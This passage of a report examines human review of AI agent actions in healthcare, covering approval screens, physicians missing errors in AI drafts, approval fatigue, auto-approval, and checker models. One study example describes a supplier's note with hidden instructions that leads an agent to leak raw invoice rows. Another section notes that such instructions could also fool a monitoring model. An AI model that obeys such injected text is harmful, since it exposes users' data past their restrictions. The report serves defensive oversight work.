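| The laboratory puts a potassium result on the same page | Asks the physician, because the rule doesn't cover potassium |
| Lakeside changes its fax number | Holds the result until staff confirm the new number and the physician updates the rule |
| Lakeside requests the addiction-treatment note | Asks the physician, and checks whether Maria's consent covers the note |
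| Her insurer requests the same kidney result | Asks a reviewer, because the recipient and purpose differ and the minimum-necessary rule applies |
| The eGFR falls to 28 | Alerts the physician at once and holds the fax |
| A fourth result arrives in February | Asks whether to renew the rule |
| The agent proposes a new metformin dose | Asks the physician, because the rule covers only faxes |

Under a narrow rule, the agent has to interrupt the physician about the potassium result, even though kidney specialists usually want to know a patient's potassium. The physician would probably add potassium to the rule after the first interruption. Widening a rule after seeing a real example is safer than starting with "all laboratory results", which might include an HIV test.

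A standing rule would work less well for the metformin itself. Suppose that in January the physician had allowed the agent to halve Maria's dose once during 2026 if her eGFR fell to between 30 and 44. The November result would have met every condition, and the agent would have halved the dose because of a sample taken while she was dehydrated. Requiring two low results at least two weeks apart would have prevented this, but the physician would have had to think of that in January. Hospitals let nurses adjust some drugs under written protocols, but a nurse who finds the patient vomiting can set the protocol aside and call the physician.

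Maria could also set rules for her own agent, for example allowing it to send her home blood pressure readings to the clinic every Friday until March. The clinic would have to decide whether to trust that she had authorized each message. According to Flexpa, no standard yet lets a provider verify that a patient authorized a specific piece of software to take a specific action, or that the permission is still in force. Incoming readings do little harm if the clinic labels them as unverified. If the agent asks the clinic to send records out, a staff member should first call Maria on the number in her chart.

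## What reviewers notice, and how often to ask them

A confirmation protects Maria Alvarez only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. In experiments, people refuse harmful actions more often when the screen shows more facts, but they take longer and still approve some harmful actions. A clinic has to decide how often to ask reviewers, as well as what to show them.

### Four versions of one approval screen

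*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers approved or refused actions that an AI agent proposed in email, shared documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, for 960 in all. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set.

The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also showed the user's restriction and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth organised the third screen's facts around the consequence. One sentence directly above the buttons stated what the action and the earlier steps would do together, and the screen highlighted the log entries that sentence was based on.

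| Screen | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time | Workload rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the benefit of organising them is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between tasks and volunteers, people using the fourth screen approved harmful actions at a rate 7.9 percentage points lower than people using the third (95 percent credible interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). Only 20 people used each screen, and the arrangement may have made no difference.

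The fourth screen took people twice as long as the first, felt much harder to use and led them to refuse more legitimate actions. Those refusals would matter more in a clinic, where nearly all proposals are likely to be sound. If 10 of every 1,000 proposals were harmful and the study's rates still applied, replacing the first screen with the fourth would stop about 3 more harmful actions, block about 58 more legitimate ones and add nearly five hours of reading. That is about an hour and a half for each harmful action stopped, close to what Green and colleagues calculated for their dialog in emergency departments. A clinic could justify spending that time on prescriptions but not on appointment reminders.

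The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, not clinicians, and none of the actions was medical. Physicians know more about metformin than most volunteers know about invoices, but they often work in a hurry and would rarely see a harmful proposal. The study is better evidence for showing reviewers exact details and restrictions than for any particular error rate in a clinic.

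### Harm that builds up over several steps

Some harmful actions look harmless on their own. In one of the study's examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request breaks the user's restriction only because of the raw rows the agent copied into the file several steps earlier.

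Maria's referral could go wrong in the same way. The agent might read her addiction-treatment note along with her kidney results, then write a one-page "Kidney history" that mentions the treatment. A list of attachment titles would show nothing unusual. To catch this, the software has to record what the agent read before it wrote each file. Hossain and colleagues use a cautious rule:

*origins of a new file = the origins of every file the agent read to write it*

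The screen could show "The agent read the 2017 addiction-treatment note before writing this". That message wouldn't prove that the agent copied anything from the note, but it would give the reviewer a reason to open the page.

Prescriptions can also be harmful in combination. One clinician might confirm a blood pressure drug such as lisinopril in March, another a water tablet in May, and a third a strong anti-inflammatory for a sore knee in June. All three are common prescriptions, but together they can injure the kidneys. A before-and-after table for the anti-inflammatory alone would not show this risk. The screen should show the combined effect: "With this drug, Maria will be taking three medicines that together can damage her kidneys."

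One sentence may not be enough when a violation depends on links across several steps. In such cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with the plain log and 7 of 30 with the organised screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a compact diagram or a step-by-step account instead, but they have not tested either.

### Errors that physicians missed in drafted replies

Physicians also miss errors, including dangerous ones. Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulation. They published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

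- One misspelt the name of a drug.
- One gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and on average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four. Between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited.

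Counting edits is a poor way to judge a review. At least 65 percent of physicians missed each error, but no more than 45 percent sent the draft unedited, so at least 20 percent must have changed something else and left the error in.

The errors about the blood clot and the child were omissions, since the drafts did not mention an emergency. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the child's condition. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that omissions are especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice what is missing.

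Afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made physicians less vigilant. If so, better models could make the remaining errors harder to catch. But the simulation included only four faulty drafts, and it can't show how many emergencies the same physicians would have missed if they had written the replies themselves.

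Reviewers have done better in other settings. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, a system that interviewed actors playing patients and drafted notes and messages for a primary care physician to approve. The physicians consistently corrected details the AI had made up.

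The difference may come from what the reviewers knew. A clinician who dictated a note remembers the visit, and g-AMIE's reviewers had structured notes of each consultation. The physicians in Biro's simulation were answering fictitious patients, so they were more like a reviewer who first learns of Maria's dose change from the confirmation screen.

### The work of editing

If reviewers correct drafts thoroughly, the drafts may save little work. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the editing burden with data from 146,000 message exchanges at Dartmouth's rural health system. For several hundred messages, they compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written. Their score combines two shares:

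*precision = share of the draft that the clinician would keep*

*recall = share of the clinician's reply that is already in the draft*

*score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with added guidance on what clinicians' replies contain, had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. A clinician would delete about four fifths of such a draft and still have to write more than half of the reply. The score averaged 0.26 over the messages, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as 26 percent less editing.

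One clinician's reply, used as a draft for another clinician, scored only 0.24. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences in judgement and style, so a heavily edited draft isn't necessarily wrong.

One consistent weakness of the drafts was that they rarely asked about symptoms. Clinicians did so in 36 percent of their replies, but models without added guidance did so in only 2 percent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI suggested she might need to adjust her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. An agent that proposes an action without asking a necessary question creates the same problem for its reviewer.

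The Dartmouth researchers warn that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing one, but have not yet measured the time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft helps substantially only when physicians need to edit less than 30 percent of it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and drafts from newer ones may already need less editing.

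Unwanted drafts also take time to review. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from EHR logs that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4 percent of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, although 80 percent of messages received no response. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings in hospital pilots more generally. A clinic can reduce the burden by stopping its agent from preparing proposals that reviewers rarely use.

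### How approval fatigue develops

Clinicians already dismiss many EHR warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug-safety alerts.

An override can be the right decision. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode about half of 157,483 alerts. The researchers judged about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. But clinicians overrode 78 percent of the alerts about kidney function, and only 12 percent of those overrides were appropriate. Maria's physician may therefore have learned to dismiss the type of warning that matters for her metformin.

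Software developers now face a similar stream of requests from coding agents, which often ask before running commands or changing files. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note that a single task can trigger dozens of requests. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent said this.

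Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported doing this more often than their peers for six of the seven types of action in the survey. These self-reports can't establish a cause, but they give little reason to expect that training clinicians about the dangers of agents would be enough to ensure careful review.

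Developers who inspected exact before-and-after code changes were less likely to approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to personal data. This association is consistent with the argument for showing a reviewer the old and new doses side by side.

Many users turn off approval requests. New users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions and give it more freedom as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and in another 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. People seldom report sessions that go well, so these numbers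 don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

### Choosing which actions to confirm

The simplest remedy is to ask only about actions that are serious or hard to undo. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends letting agents read data without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter checks to actions such as deleting data or contacting outsiders. It also advises using fixed rules to set the level of risk. A language model that has read the same misleading document as the agent might classify a dangerous action as safe.

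Maria's clinic could divide its agent's work like this:

| Action | If it is wrong | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve her last four kidney results | Nothing changes in the record | Nobody, within the agent's access limits |
| Draft a letter and leave it unsent | Staff delete it | Nobody until someone wants to send it |
| Move a routine check-up by a day | Maria can move it back | Software; Maria receives a notice with an undo link |
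| Fax a new result under a standing rule | An outsider may see one result | Software checks every limit in the rule |
| Send the first referral to a new clinic | Nobody can recall the records | A physician or trained staff member |
| Halve her metformin | She may take the wrong dose for months | Her physician |
| Start an opioid | She could suffer serious harm | Her physician, with two-factor authentication |

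No trial in healthcare has tested such a scheme. The best experimental support comes from coding, where Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time with or without YoloFS, but users faced fewer interruptions with it. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and YoloFS held the remaining changes until the user reviewed them.

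An EHR could hold draft notes and unsigned orders in the same way, but it couldn't take back a fax it had already sent. The clinic also has to review its categories when something goes wrong. If moved appointments sometimes cause patients to miss a timed blood test, moving those appointments should require confirmation.

Patient photographs and automatic checks of patient references add no requests at all.

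### Grouping requests and making them easy to refuse

Grouping related actions for one patient reduces interruptions. It could also expose a conflict, such as a permanent dose cut alongside a kidney test meant to find out whether the cut is necessary.

The evidence for grouping is limited. YoloFS lets users review a session's changes together, but Zhong and colleagues tested the system as a whole, so their results don't isolate the effect of grouping. Large groups can also be hard to check. In Wu's survey, 55 percent of developers had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes across several files. A clinic should group actions that belong to the same decision about the same patient, rather than all the actions that accumulated overnight.

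Reviewers also need an easy way to edit or refuse. In the g-AMIE study, physicians accepted the AI's messages in 93.3 percent of scenarios, with or without edits. But they judged that the messages needed no clinically significant edits in only 55 percent of scenarios, so many acceptable messages still needed a correction. The physicians wanted more flexible ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly.

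On Maria's screen, "Keep current dose" should be as large as the button that changes it, and neither should be preselected. Refusing should take one click, with an optional list of reasons such as "result may be temporary". Requiring the physician to type an explanation to refuse but not to approve favours approval. None of these studies compared button designs, so the case for equal effort rests mainly on common sense.

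### Sending weakly supported cases to people

Another approach is to have a person review a case when the evidence is weak. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, tested this with a small diagnostic model that can run on a hospital's own computers. After the model had gathered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, the software hid the model's reasoning and diagnosis, asked the same model whether the facts alone were enough for a diagnosis, and converted the answer into a score from 0 to 1.

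The model diagnosed 84 percent of 551 acute cases correctly. It was right in 98.9 percent of the half with the highest scores, and the other half contained 85 of its 88 mistakes. A clinician reviewing only that other half would find an error in nearly one case in three, compared with about one in six across all cases. Finding errors more often might help reviewers stay alert, although the study didn't test that.

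The method worked less well when the model was less accurate. On cases from many specialties, the same model was right less than half the time, and every case went to a clinician under the researchers' safety rule. That rule required statistical confidence that at least 95 percent of the automatically accepted diagnoses were correct. This threshold still allows up to one error in 20, which would be far too many for prescriptions.

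Routing also depends on what the agent has gathered. If it never retrieved the nurse's note about Maria's dehydration, a result of 38 might look like strong support for the dose cut, so the fixed search for recent notes has to run before the software scores the evidence. Even then, a high score should not exempt an opioid order from confirmation, because the score doesn't measure how much harm a wrong decision would do.

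### Screening by a second model

A second model can check proposals before a person sees them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* tested six open models on 416 agent runs that each contained a planted error, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory check. A majority vote of the six models caught 87 percent of the errors, a program with fixed rules caught 71 percent, and the two methods together caught 97 percent.

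Combining the rules with the models' majority vote helped because they missed different errors. The majority vote caught every wrong medical code, while the rules caught none. The rules caught 70 percent of misreported clinical values, compared with 35 percent for the models. The researcher also used the rules to select the correct runs for comparison, so the study can't show how many false alarms the combined system would raise in a hospital.

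The models needed to see the EHR's actual replies to the agent. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they couldn't detect errors that left that answer unchanged. Adding the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching misreported values, perhaps because a plausible explanation made the wrong value seem correct. Despite its medical training, MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the five general-purpose models caught them all.

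False alarms become a problem when errors are rare. If 1 percent of proposals were faulty, only 25 percent of the strongest model's warnings would be correct. In 1,000 proposals, it would raise about 34 warnings and catch 8 or 9 of the 10 faulty ones. A physician who read only those 34 would save a great deal of time but miss one or two faulty proposals. For serious actions, the screening should therefore add a warning to the confirmation screen instead of replacing the reviewer.

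Software can also block clear violations without asking a language model. Hossain and colleagues' monitor tracks where each file came from and compares a proposed action with the user's restriction. With one small agent, it cut the number of runs that ended in harm from 52 to 6 out of 120. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks (83.3 percent) with the monitor on, compared with 104 without it. But the monitor needs a complete record. When it had only partial records and blocked every uncertain case, legitimate completion fell to 76.7 percent.

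A hospital could use rules to block definite violations, such as a mismatched patient reference, and show uncertain findings to the reviewing physician as warnings. A general "high risk" label would give the physician nothing to check, so each warning should identify the missing evidence, for example "The software could not check whether this file contains the addiction-treatment note".

### Should proven agents act alone?

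Since people miss so many errors, confirmation may give false comfort. A physician's click can make an action look safe and shift the blame for it to the physician, even if they had only seconds to read. On this view, an agent with a good record should act without confirmation, and people should spend their time on audits and difficult cases.

Recent experience in coding supports part of this argument. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, instead of asking the user about each. In Anthropic's tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. The company announced it as the default for several plans in August 2026 and extended it to most Claude apps in October.

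Wang and colleagues argue for keeping people involved because a hidden instruction that deceives an agent may also deceive the model checking it. A model also can't infer facts that nobody recorded. For example, Maria might have told her physician at the end of a visit that she had already stopped taking metformin. When Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and none relied on a language model alone. Anthropic's change came later, so industry practice now supports their argument less than it did then.

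Results from coding also don't transfer easily to prescriptions, because developers can often restore a file, but a clinician can't undo the weeks Maria spent on the wrong dose. Even in coding, though, 40 percent of the harmful incidents whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine were irreparable.

A good record also needs more evidence than people may expect. If an audit finds no serious errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, a standard approximation gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

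*highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After 2,000 referrals with no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.15 percent. A hospital sending 40,000 referrals a year might then have as many as 60. The estimate applies only to the version of the agent that the hospital audited and to cases similar to those in the audit.

Approvals can't substitute for that audit. If reviewers miss two thirds of an agent's errors, as the physicians did in Biro's simulation, the agent could have thousands of approvals and still have a poor record. Someone has to carefully examine a random sample of completed actions, including what happened to the patients afterwards.

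An agent that passes such an audit could reasonably act alone on appointments and other actions that are easy to reverse. Dose changes and first disclosures to a new recipient should still need confirmation. A reviewer who catches only a third of the errors still prevents harm, as long as the hospital doesn't weaken its other safeguards because a person has clicked "approve".

### Measuring the quality of review

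Few of the actions that agents propose will be wrong, so a clinic could wait months to learn whether its reviewers are paying attention. It can find out sooner by adding invented proposals with known faults, such as an old blood test or an extra attachment, to the reviewers' work. The software must make these proposals impossible to carry out, and should tell reviewers about each test immediately after they answer. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags.

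The faults should include omissions, since a reviewer who spots a wrong dose may still overlook a missing allergy. The clinic also has to count how often reviewers refuse sound proposals, because someone who refuses everything would catch every planted error. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* solves this problem for models with a measure that works equally well for people:

*discrimination = share of faulty proposals refused − share of sound proposals refused*

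A reviewer who approves everything or refuses everything scores 0. On this measure, reviewers using Hossain's four screens scored 37, 47, 55 and 62 percentage points. The fuller screens helped people tell harmful actions from legitimate ones rather than just making them refuse more.

Other measures help explain a poor score:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from display to answer | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the screen | A long time may mean that the phone rang |
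| Changes made before approval | Details that the agent often gets wrong | Many edits are matters of style, and an edited draft may still contain the error |
| Requests per reviewer per day | Whether attention falls as the workload rises | Ten simple requests may take less effort than one difficult one |
| Errors found after approval | Faults that reached the record or the patient | Nobody finds some errors, so the count is too low |

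A clinic needs to plant a fair number of errors before it draws conclusions. If its reviewers catch 14 of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 48 to 85 percent. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 78 percent. Most clinics would have to combine results from several reviewers over several months, which also makes it harder to use the test to punish individuals.

The clinic should change how it uses its agent based on the results. If physicians catch most planted errors in the morning but few after their fortieth request, the clinic should send them fewer requests. If they fail to notice at any hour that a blood test is old, the screen should show the test's date more prominently.
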